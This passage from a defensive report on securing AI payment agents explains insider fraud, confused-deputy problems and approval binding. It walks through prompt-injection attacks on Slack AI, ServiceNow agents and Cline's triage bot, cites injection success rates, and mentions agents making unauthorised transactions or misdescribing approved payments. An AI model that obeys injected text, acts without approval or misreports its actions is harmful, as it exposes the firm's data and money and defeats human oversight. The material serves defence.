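All three sets of figures leave out insiders whose actions nobody discovered. Suppose that 100 insiders steal crudely and another 100 hide their tracks well. If half of the crude thefts end up in court records but only a tenth of the careful ones do, a researcher will find 50 crude cases and 10 careful ones. Crude thefts then make up 83% of the sample, although they are only half of the total. More generally, if π is the true share of crude thefts, and q and r are the chances that a crude or a careful theft reaches the sample, the share of crude thefts that the researcher sees is

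πq / (πq + (1 − π)r).

Such a bias could partly explain the finding that insiders rarely needed technical skill, because skilled insiders may be better at avoiding detection. The known cases still show that simple methods can work.

Employers also choose which cases to report. Cummings and colleagues note that many victims do not seek prosecution because the case is hard to prove, the loss is small, the likely sentence is mild or the publicity would hurt. This removes many small thefts from the sample and probably makes the typical loss look larger than it is. The 32-month average time to detection could be too short or too long. It leaves out undiscovered frauds, which makes it too short, but the missing small cases may include many that employers stopped quickly, which would make it too long.

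Neither CERT study compared its insiders with honest colleagues in the same jobs. For example, Randazzo and colleagues report that at least 27% of the insiders they studied had financial difficulties. A firm can't use this to identify thieves without knowing how many honest bank employees had financial difficulties too.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customer data. Coinbase (2025) said the agents had abused their access to support systems but had exposed no passwords, funds or private keys, which are the secret codes that control cryptocurrency holdings. Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) lists what the criminals wanted, including names, addresses, account data and images of identity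 documents.

The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, so the bribed agents did not need the power to move anyone's money. The agents supplied details that only the real company should have had, which would make the story more convincing. The customers were like honest approvers who receive false information.

The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. The company said that under 1% of its users were affected and promised to reimburse customers tricked into sending funds. It estimated that the incident could cost it up to $400 million. In her newsletter, Molly White notes that the support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. A gang hoping for $20 million could easily afford to offer an agent several years'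 pay.

Coinbase had detected unauthorised access to data in the months before the ransom demand and dismissed the people involved, according to *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025). But dismissing them could not recover the data they had already copied. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports an arrest in December, seven months after the disclosure.

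A limit on access would work earlier than an alarm. For example, the software could let a support agent view a customer's record only while the agent is assigned an open request from that customer. In the example firm, all 60 members of the payments channel can read the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number, which is most of what a criminal would need to write a believable email about the shelving. The channel could instead show just that a payment is waiting, with the details on a page that only the managers can open.

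### Deceived staff at Twitter

The intruders who took over well-known Twitter accounts in July 2020 also relied on the company's employees, but without their knowledge. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates virtual currency companies in the state, investigated the attack using subpoenas, witness interviews and documents, according to CNN (2020).

On the afternoon of July 14, people phoned several Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT help desk. They said they were calling about a problem the employee had reported with the VPN, the software that connects people working from home to the company's network. According to SecureWorld, VPN trouble had become common at Twitter after the sudden move to remote work, and many employees did need help. The callers directed the employees they phoned to a fake VPN login page to enter their passwords. According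 to SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials*, the callers had apparently studied employees' job titles and duties in advance.

Vumetric's *Twitter Hack* (2020) reports that the intruders took about 24 hours to get from their first calls to the accounts they wanted. They reached the accounts through internal tools that Twitter's staff used for account support. The accounts included those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and Apple, and the intruders used them to promise victims a 100% return on bitcoin. The regulator found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped.

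A Twitter employee who hung up and called the help desk's usual number would have learned that the original call was fake. That check wouldn't have helped at Coinbase, where the support agents knew they were working for criminals. A firm that can't predict which problem it will face needs both a way for honest staff to verify requests and a limit on what each employee's account can access.

It also helped the callers to know that the VPN kept failing and roughly who did what, which almost any employee could have told them. In the example firm, a careless or talkative member of the channel could reveal that one of the two finance managers is on holiday, and a caller could then claim to be passing on her instructions.

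### Knowing the routine and the threshold

An insider already knows when the checks take place. One insider told Randazzo and colleagues that he timed his activity to avoid the ends of months, quarters and years, when an audit was most likely. In the example firm, staff would also know which days the most invoices arrive and which manager asks fewer questions.

Insiders also know about approval thresholds. Cummings and colleagues warn that thefts can stay below the amount that needs a manager's approval, and they use the same example of $10,000. In one of their cases, an accountant put an invented employee on a client's payroll and used it to pay herself for six years. She took more than $100,000, or only about $1,400 a month. The client's owner, who was also her supervisor, discovered the theft when she was preparing to buy a house and found money missing from an account.

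Keeping the threshold secret would be impractical, since staff have to work with it. The firm could instead have the software pick small payments at random for a full check. If it picks each payment with probability p, an insider who makes n false payments has at least one of them checked with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the frauds that Cummings and colleagues found to have lasted 32 months or more, the insiders stole 58 times on average, excluding one extreme case. With p at 5%, the software would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of 58 false payments. On average, though, the first one it picked would be the twentieth, so the firm might choose a higher rate for payments to new suppliers. The checker must also get the evidence from someone other than the person who entered the payment, or the insider can supply false documents.

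The firm should also add up what it pays each supplier. Two $9,000 invoices in one week could then need approval even though neither would alone. Neither rule requires managers to approve every small payment.

### The facts behind an approval

The two employees who altered credit reports show how much an insider can do without approving anything. Similarly, the person who enters purchase orders in the example firm could record an order for shelves that nobody needs, and an accomplice could send a matching invoice. The payment would pass the agent's check, even though both documents came from the same fraud.

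More senior people can control the information more thoroughly. Randazzo and colleagues describe a currency trader who lost his bank more than $600 million while appearing to be one of its best performers. He had written much of the software the bank used to record and audit trades, and he kept changing it to hide his own. Auditing staff became suspicious, but they reported to the trader's supervisor and were told to stop raising concerns in case the trader became frustrated and quit.

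The bank employed people to check the trader, but he controlled the records they used, and his supervisor decided what they could do about their doubts. A firm can keep one person from controlling the records by having different people order goods, confirm delivery and maintain the software. The approval page should show who entered each fact and when, using the software's own records rather than the agent's summary. If the same employee ordered the shelves and confirmed their arrival, the software could hold the payment until someone else had seen them.

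These measures would not stop a dishonest finance manager from approving a payment she knew was false. The firm also needs a check that she does not control, such as an outside accountant who regularly compares a sample of approved payments with confirmations directly from suppliers. The accountant should report to the chief executive rather than either finance manager.

### Who noticed, and whom they told

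In 61% of the incidents that Randazzo and colleagues studied, people with no responsibility for security detected the insider (customers in 35%, supervisors in 13% and other staff in 13%). Auditing or monitoring procedures detected the insider in 22%. System logs helped to identify the person responsible afterwards in 74% of the incidents.

Cummings and colleagues found a larger role for audits, which uncovered 41% of the frauds whose method of detection was known. Customer complaints, suspicious colleagues and other non-technical means uncovered 39%, and fraud-monitoring software only 6%. Software may stop more fraud than these figures suggest, because a fraud blocked at the first attempt may never become a criminal case. Even so, people found most of the frauds that software had not blocked.

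In the banking study, someone else knew at least part of what the insider was planning or doing in 85% of the incidents. But most of those people were involved or stood to benefit, so they had little reason to speak up. Co-workers knew in 22% of the incidents, which is a more realistic measure of how often a colleague might have warned the employer.

A warning doesn't stop an insider unless someone acts on it. Cummings and colleagues describe a temporary bank employee who stole 12 deposit bags containing more than $92,000 over three months. All 12 customers complained that their deposits had not reached their accounts, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint. A single list of these complaints would have made the pattern visible much sooner.

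The example firm could name one person outside the finance team to receive concerns about payments, and a second in case the concern is about the first. Both staff and suppliers should be able to reach them. Cummings and colleagues recommend a way to report anonymously, which may matter most to a junior employee who suspects her own manager.

### What monitoring may cost

Close monitoring could make junior staff feel like suspects, which may make them less willing to report what they see. This would be a serious loss, because many frauds came to light through people rather than software. Randazzo and colleagues warn that creating "an environment of mistrust" would be counterproductive, but they give no measurements to support this. Neither they nor Cummings and colleagues tested whether monitoring changes how often employees report concerns, so the objection is plausible, but these studies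 can't show whether it is right.

Monitoring software could cause mistrust by flagging far more honest employees than dishonest ones. Suppose that one of the example firm's 200 employees is dishonest, and that the software flags a dishonest person 80% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. It will flag about ten honest employees and at most one who is dishonest, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags will be innocent. If managers treat each flag as an accusation, they will soon offend a good part of the finance team.

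There is also some evidence that checking people's work helps. In the 2012 study, customer service staff stole for an average of ten months before they were caught, compared with 41 months for accounting staff. Cummings and colleagues suggest that customer service work may have been easier to audit. They also mention a financial institution that bans paper and pencils from its call centre, where supervisors watch the staff from a raised floor. They present this as a way to protect customer data but do not report whether it reduced theft or how the staff responded.

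The example firm has little reason to record everything an employee types, since it can check payments and changes to records without doing so. It should apply the same checks to managers, who stole more and for longer in the 2012 study. It should treat rule-breaking for convenience, which Verizon found to be more common than theft, differently from theft. An employee who has emailed a spreadsheet home may need an easier way to work remotely, and is more likely to admit the mistake if the firm doesn't treat it as a crime.

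Before starting the checks, the firm should tell staff what it will record, who can see it and what happens after a flag. It could also ask them in an anonymous survey whether they would report a suspicious payment, and ask again six months later. If fewer say yes the second time, the firm should find out why before extending the monitoring.

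## When an agent acts on text written by people with less access

The example firm checks the payments and record changes that staff make from their own accounts. But a junior employee or a supplier can also cause a payment by writing something the agent will read, and the log will then show only the agent's account. A manager might not see the action beforehand, because the agent pays smaller bills, answers questions and updates records without asking anyone. The fifth premise in the argument for approval, that harmful actions reach the gate, is false whenever someone's text leads the agent to do harm through an action it takes without asking.

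### The confused deputy

Engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record statistics there. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

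The compiler used the customer's authority to write the customer's output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied to which file. Hardy called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that has broad rights and can be led to use them by someone who lacks them.

The obvious repairs had drawbacks. Banning debugging output from the protected directory would have stopped people with a good reason to write there, while banning it only from the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let the compiler state whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy's last list of conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

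He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. They could not give it a capability for the billing file, because they would not have one.

The example firm's agent can pay any account, so a supplier whose invoice contains an account number is in much the same position as the customer who typed a file name. A payment template for each supplier works like a capability, because it already contains the right account. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents in general. But an agent choosing among 300 templates can still pay the wrong supplier if an email influences its choice. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates the problem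 to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input has affected something it should not.

### Prompt injection

Unlike the compiler, which received the file name separately from its own code, a language model receives an email, a spreadsheet cell and the user's own instruction in a single stream of text (*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, 2026). Prompt injection is text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when the attacker cannot address the model and instead puts the text where the model will read it later.

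Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give some parts priority over others. This helps a good deal, but following the labels is a learned behavior that can fail in a way that an operating system's file permissions do not.

A supplier's email can mislead an agent without any injection, for example by falsely saying that the supplier has changed banks. A person might believe that too, and the firm can check it by phoning the supplier. An injection instead changes the agent's task. The agent might start by reading an invoice and end by forwarding the finance manager's mail. Phoning the supplier would not prevent that, so the firm has to limit what the agent can do after it has read the invoice.

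### The low-water-mark rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, who was working on secure military computers, described a way to set such a limit. Every process and every file gets an integrity level, which is higher the more the organisation trusts it. When a process s reads a file o, its level I(s) falls to the lower of the two:

I(s) becomes min(I(s), I(o)).

The process may then change a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own:

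I(o) ≤ I(s).

Under the low-water-mark rule, a process is trusted no more than the least trusted thing it has read. A process also may not start another process with a higher trust level than its own.

The example firm could give level 3 to supplier bank records and the payment system, level 2 to messages from staff, and level 1 to anything from outside. The agent starts the day at level 3. When it opens the shelving company's email, its level drops to min(3, 1) = 1. It can still draft a reply or write a note at level 1, but it can no longer change a bank record. This happens whether or not the email contains an injection, so nobody has to detect one.

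Biba proved that if information can pass from one file to another through any number of processes, the last file's level cannot be higher than the first's. This is because a process's level can be no higher than that of anything it has read, and it can write only to files at or below its own level. The agent's notes therefore need levels too. If it summarised the email in a file marked level 3, a new copy of the agent could later read that file and act on the supplier's text with full trust.

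Under the rule, a process's level can only fall until someone restarts the process. The payment agent has to read an invoice before paying it, so a strict version of the rule would prevent the agent from ever paying anything.

The firm can avoid this by controlling where each detail of a payment comes from. The software could take the account from the supplier's template and the amount from a purchase order that a second employee had confirmed, and use the invoice only to find the right order. It could also mark each order as paid to prevent duplicate payments. An injected instruction could then at worst make the firm pay a genuine debt early. Any other change to a level 3 record would go to a manager once the agent had read outside text, whatever the amount.

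Biba also considered letting the process write to the file and lowering the file's level instead. This would make a bad change visible but would not prevent it. The firm can use the same idea by showing the manager that a new account number came from an unconfirmed email.

### Two demonstrations in office software

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed in August 2024 that someone with an account in the workspace could get data from private channels they did not belong to by posting in a public channel. When a victim with access to the private data later asked a question, Slack AI read the post along with the victim's private messages, even if the victim had not joined the public channel. Its answer could include a link that sent the private data to an outside website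 when clicked.

Slack AI had permission to read everything it read, because the victim did. But it gave the stranger's post the same authority as the victim's question, and nothing stopped it from putting private data into a link to an outside site. Salesforce, which owns Slack, told Candid.Technology that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data (*Slack AI vulnerable to prompt injection*). Slack AI has changed a great deal since then.

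ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested it with a low-privileged user who could create tickets but not read other people's. He put instructions in the description of one of the user's tickets. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent recruited another agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user an administrator's role and to send data out by email.

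ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, and the software ignored who had written the ticket. The low-water-mark rule would have stopped the attack when the first agent tried to recruit the second. After reading a ticket from a low-privileged user, the first agent would have dropped to that user's level and could not have started an agent with a higher one.

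The default settings put the agents on the same team and let them find each other. The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that ServiceNow said the system was working as intended and made its documentation clearer about the risks. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties on separate teams and using supervised execution, in which a person reviews each action first, for any tool that can change records or send email. It also warns about a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits when people take the risk seriously, but customers can change these settings without buying anything.

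Neither PromptArmor nor AppOmni reported that criminals had used these methods. A more severe ServiceNow flaw from the same period was an authentication failure that let outsiders impersonate users. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports no evidence of attacks using that flaw either.

### The attack on Cline

In February 2026 a similar weakness led to real harm. Cline is a coding agent that developers install on their own computers. Its maker used another AI agent to sort the bug reports that anybody with a free account could file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On February 9, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a finding that an attacker could take control of the sorting agent through text in a bug report. The attacker could then get the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

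Cline removed the sorting agent that day but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. On February 17, somebody used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the agent program used in *Agents of Chaos*. People downloaded this version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so it was available. OpenClaw is not malicious, but the attacker could have added malware instead. Khan concluded that someone had found his test and repeated it against Cline before Cline fixed the problem. This account of how the credential was stolen relies partly on his reconstruction.

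The person who filed the bug report needed no access rights at Cline. The sorting agent only needed to read reports and attach labels, but it could also run commands on a system that shared storage with the one that published releases. Limiting the agent to choosing from a fixed list of labels would have been much safer, as would keeping the release system separate. Requiring a maintainer to approve each new version would have given Cline another chance to stop the attack, provided the stolen credential could not publish without that approval.

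Requiring approval for the sorting agent's labels would not have prevented the damage, which came from an ability that nobody had thought of as part of its job. The example firm should list everything its agent's account can do, including what it can reach through shared folders and saved passwords, before deciding what needs approval.

### Answers that everyone in the channel can read

In Slack AI's case, an attacker planted instructions that moved data from a person with more access to one with less. An honest question can have the same effect. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) takes an example from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel and connects it with her own credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens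 the salary files, which the financial officer is allowed to read, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary to everyone in the channel.

No approval gate is likely to catch this, since most gates hold payments and deletions and let answers through. Kolhe's remedy is to let the agent use only what every recipient may see. If R is the set of people who can read the answer, and P(r) is the set of data that person r may read, then the agent may use only

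⋂ P(r), for all r in R.

The software works this out before it fetches anything, so the salaries never reach the model. This is safer than removing them from a finished answer, because a filter may miss a figure that the model has rephrased.

In the example firm's payments channel, R contains all 60 members. If a finance manager asks in the channel how much the firm has paid the shelving company this year, the agent can use only what the contractor may also see, which is probably not enough to answer. It could instead reply in a private message, where she is the only recipient. The firm also has to count people who may join the channel later as recipients, since new members can usually read old messages.

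Under this method, one guest with few rights makes the agent much less useful to everyone else in the channel. Kolhe, who works on AI agents at Okta, which sells access-control software, gives no measurements of this. He warns that the method gives wrong answers if the firm's permission records are wrong.

The same calculation can cover data sent outside the firm. Kolhe describes a flaw found in 2025 in Anthropic's software for connecting agents to Slack, in which an agent could put private data into a link. Slack automatically fetched the link to preview it, which sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking. If the software had treated the outside website as a recipient with no permissions, the shared set would have been empty and the software would have refused to post the link.

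### How often agents follow injected text

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, measured how often such attacks succeed on a working system. They ran OpenClaw on a real server with test email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. With each of five models, they tried 169 times to get the agent to leak files, switch off a firewall, run unknown code, forward a summary of the inbox or send money. Some of the texts included a fake record of approvals. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, by where the text appeared, with the number of attempts per model in brackets.

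| Model | Group chat (15) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Code repositories (4) | Public web posts (50) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

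The group-chat result is the most relevant to a shared payments channel, and using a better model did not change it. Zhao and colleagues traced part of the reason to OpenClaw's code, which gave messages from group members the same label as the user's own instructions, but gave tool results, such as emails, a different one. The models therefore followed what looked like a request from their user, even when the attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and could not message it privately. Developers could fix this by having the software check each sender's account and reserve the user's label for people who may direct the agent.

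The email figures depend much more on the model, and newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from the kind of automated attacker OpenAI also uses in training. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied a harder test of 1,810 selected attacks. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

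Anthropic's Opus 5 did better on a Gray Swan test, with an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. As a browser agent, it resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. The two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so these figures don't show which model is safer.

A small failure rate can still matter to a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, which is Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's internal test, then 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

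1 − (1 − 0.0021)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%.

Real attempts are not independent, and most attackers are less skilled than OpenAI's attackers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly notes that such rates are not the probability of a breach. But the supplier can send as many emails as it likes, and the firm may not notice the ones that fail.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a supplier normally could not, but an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. How well a model resisted depended more on who had trained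 it, and how, than on its general ability.

All such figures need care because these tests are easy to score wrongly. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audited one benchmark and found that it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. This gave a success rate of 21.7%, when the true rate on the same recorded runs was 1.2%. For a payment agent, that is like counting every payment to the shelving company as a theft. Another fault kept 91% of the attack texts from reaching the agent, but the benchmark still counted them as attempts, which could make a weak model look safe.

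### Keeping the plan away from the text

Some defences do not depend on how well the model resists malicious instructions. In 2025 researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published one called CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from outside. For example, if a finance manager asks the agent to pay this week's shelving invoice provided it matches the order, CaMeL fixes the steps for checking and paying the invoice before the agent reads it.

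1. A "privileged" model sees her request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, reads the amount, compares it with the order and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs something from the invoice, it calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the text and returns the amount but has no tools.
3. The software records where each value came from and who may see it.
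4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against fixed rules. For instance, a rule might say that an account number must never come from an invoice.

An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a step, because the program has already been written. It could make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, but the comparison with the order would expose that. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs with planted attacks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive. The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, so somebody at the firm has to write good rules.

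FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published the same year, is closer to Biba's rule. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for how far to trust it and one for who may read it, and ordinary software checks both before a tool call. To keep an incoming email from immediately lowering the agent's trust label, FIDES can store the email under a name and show the agent only the name. The agent can then file or forward the email without reading it. If it needs one fact, it can have a separate model answer a narrow question, such as whether the email mentions a delivery date. The researchers found that hiding text this way let an agent complete more kinds of AgentDojo tasks securely.

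Both designs work best when the manager can say in advance what she wants. If she asks the agent to "deal with whatever the supplier needs", the plan has to come from the supplier's email, and the software can only refuse or ask her. Invoices arrive in much the same form every week, so the firm would lose little by setting the plan for them in advance.

### The Rule of Two and supervised execution

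A firm that buys its agent software may not be able to rebuild it around labels. In October 2025 Meta published a simpler guide, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes input that the firm does not trust,
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data,
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The payment agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' emails, sees the firm's accounts and sends money. ServiceNow's agents also had all three once the agent that read tickets could call the one that changed records. The firm using the payment agent could instead split the work between two agents. One would read invoices and enter the figures in a form, and the other would prepare payments from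 the form without ever seeing the invoices. The form should hold only numbers and choices from a list, because a comments field would pass the supplier's text to the second agent.

Meta offered the rule as design guidance and gave no success rates. The rule is easy to apply, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An agent that reads strangers' text and sends messages could insult a customer in the firm's name, even without access to private data.

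Supervised execution applies the approval gate to chosen tools, and Zhao and colleagues tested a version of it. A filter first checked text the agent was about to read for suspicious phrases. Fixed rules then allowed each tool call, blocked it or held it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the share of successful attacks fell from 27.2% to zero. On 123 ordinary tasks, the software held 8 of 899 tool calls and blocked one, about 1% in total.

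Those are good numbers, but Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tested the defence on only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped if the software sent it to a person, so the result depends on that person refusing it. The test still shows that a gate can catch harmful calls without holding up many harmless ones. A firm with more sensitive systems would need more rules and face more interruptions.

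The result would be weaker if the agent decided for itself when to ask. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with unclear instructions and complicated permissions. Its agents normally receive a policy that tells them when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. Adding the policy reduced the share of tests in which Astra made unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, and the share for the older Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. The tests were deliberately difficult and were not about prompt injection, but they show that agents sometimes act without approval even when told to ask first.

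Besides large payments and changes of bank details, the example firm's gate should hold any other change to a supplier's record, any message to an address the firm has not used before, and any payment whose account or amount came from outside text. To test this, an employee can email the agent from an outside test account and ask it to change the phone number of an invented supplier. The software should hold the change even if the agent tries to make it. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its settings, because a single switch, like the one AppOmni found, can turn off supervision for every tool.

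## Tying an approval to one exact action

Suppose the gate holds the $18,000 shelving payment and the finance manager approves it. The sixth premise in the argument for approval is that the software then makes the payment she approved. A few minutes may pass before the money goes out, and the agent may keep working meanwhile. It could read another email from the supplier, "correct" the account number and submit the payment again. Whether her approval covers the changed payment depends on what the software counts as approved.

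### Four things an approval can cover

An approval can cover a conversation, a kind of tool, a described action or one exact tool call. Only an approval of the exact call is safe if something changes after the manager answers.

If she approves the agent's work for a whole conversation, the agent can pay the shelving company and then anyone else until the conversation ends. Microsoft (2026) is adding a similar option to Copilot Studio, its software for building agents. When a tool call needs approval, a person will be able to approve it, approve for the session or deny it. Approving for the session saves time if the agent has twenty tickets to close. But if the agent makes payments, a session approval given in the morning could also let it pay invoices that arrive in the afternoon.

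An approval for a kind of tool, such as one given by clicking "Always allow", has no natural end. For payments, it would cover every supplier, account and amount, even though the manager approved none of these specifically.

A described action sounds much more specific. The agent writes "Pay the shelving company for invoice 2207", and the manager agrees. But at least two tool calls fit that sentence:

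pay(shelving company, account A, $18,000, invoice 2207)

pay(shelving company, account D, $18,000, invoice 2207)

Account A belongs to the supplier and account D to a thief. If the agent switches from A to D after she answers, the description she read still fits the payment. Adding the account number to the description would help her judge the request, but it would prevent the switch only if the software compared what she read with the call it was about to execute.

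With effect binding, the software keeps a copy of the tool call she approved, which names account A, and accepts her "yes" for that exact call only. If the agent then submits a call with account D, the software detects the difference and asks her again, whether the agent made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or had a good reason for the change. Effect binding protects only against changes made after she approves. If the request already contained account D when she approved it, the software would pay the thief.

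### The European rule on payment codes

Banks had to solve this problem for online payments. If a customer confirms a transfer with a code that works for any transfer, malicious software on the customer's computer can use that code to send a different amount to someone else. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking", which ties the code to one payment. The European Commission required this because remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud.

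Article 5 requires that the payer be told the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and changing either makes it invalid. The bank must also protect the details it displays to the payer from tampering. A code for paying $18,000 to the shelving company would therefore not work for $18,001 or for another payee.

Banks can choose the technology, including digital signatures. According to *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, an answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, a bank may identify the payee by account number and need not use the whole number to calculate the code, as long as it meets Article 5's requirements. The question arose because some hardware tokens accept only digits, while European account numbers also contain letters. The example firm doesn't have this problem and should use the complete number.

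The EBA's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* says that a bank that texts payment details to a customer must protect those details in transit. The SMS standard does not do this by itself, as the person who put the question to the EBA pointed out. An approval request in a chat channel has a similar weakness if someone can edit the message before the manager reads it.

Many firms pay their invoices in batches, which makes linking harder. Article 5 requires the code for a batch to be specific to the total amount and the payees. The EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* explains that the bank must link the code to every payee and that the payer should be able to check the list. Read literally, however, Article 5 does not tie each amount to its payee. If a batch pays $18,000 to the shelving company and $2,000 to a cleaning company, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor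 the list of payees. The firm's own software should bind each amount to the payee's account.

The EU has agreed on new payment rules, and the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) dates the final text to April 2026. Most of the new rules will apply only 21 months after they enter into force, according to Finologee, which sells software to banks, so Article 5 still applies for now. Article 5 does not by itself establish that an account belongs to the supplier; payee-name checks are meant to do that. It also covers only amounts and payees, while an agent's tool call may include email recipients, attachments or a change to a supplier's record.

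### What you see is what you sign

Digital signature designers have a principle called "what you see is what you sign", which means the signer's screen should show exactly what the signature covers. On paper, this is nearly automatic because the signature is on the page the person has read. An electronic device signs data, but the screen shows another program's rendering of that data. The signer has little protection if whoever controls the screen would gain from a mismatch.

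An agent often writes its own approval requests, so one that has followed an injected instruction could describe the payment to account A while it submits the payment to account D. The manager's signature would be genuine, but she would never have seen the call it approved.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets out two conditions for a sound approval. Someone who has taken control of the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action the software executes. Typing "yes" in a chat the agent can write to fails the first condition. A code on the manager's phone can still fail the second if it works for any payment.

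### Building an approval for one payment

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that meets both conditions. It runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot control, and every consequential tool call has to pass through it. The shelving payment would go through six steps.

**Put the call in a standard form.** The agent can write the same amount as "$18,000" or "18000.00 USD". *CAVA* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions, explains why software should not bind a decision to the raw text. If the manager refused a payment written one way, the agent could submit it again in another way, and the software might treat it as new. The gateway therefore converts the agent's call q into a standard description Δ:

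Δ = Canon(q).

Δ has a fixed set of fields, in a fixed order, including the tool, the supplier, the account, the amount in cents, the currency and the invoice number. ASU rejects a call that contains a field the tool does not recognise, because that field might change the payment in an unplanned way. It also rejects a call with two amounts, because it would be unclear which one counts.

**Compute a hash.** A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. ASU uses one called SHA-256:

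h = H(Δ).

The same description always gives the same h, and changing even one digit of the account number changes h. Security engineers assume that nobody can find two descriptions with the same SHA-256 hash. The software can then check a later call Δ′ by testing whether H(Δ′) = h. If the action is to send a file, the description should include a hash of the file's contents, because the agent could replace the contents and keep the name. The UT Austin slides use such a hash for a file that a person has reviewed, and also record who should receive it.

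**Let trusted software write the display.** Ordinary program code, with no language model, produces the approval page from Δ. An invoice cannot persuade this code to leave out the account number. In ASU the page lists every recipient and account, makes invisible characters visible and marks any value it has shortened. Two different calls must also look different:

if Δ ≠ Δ′, then Display(Δ) ≠ Display(Δ′).

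Otherwise the manager could read the page carefully and still not know which call she was approving. ASU can also show the agent's explanation, but only in a collapsed box labelled "untrusted".

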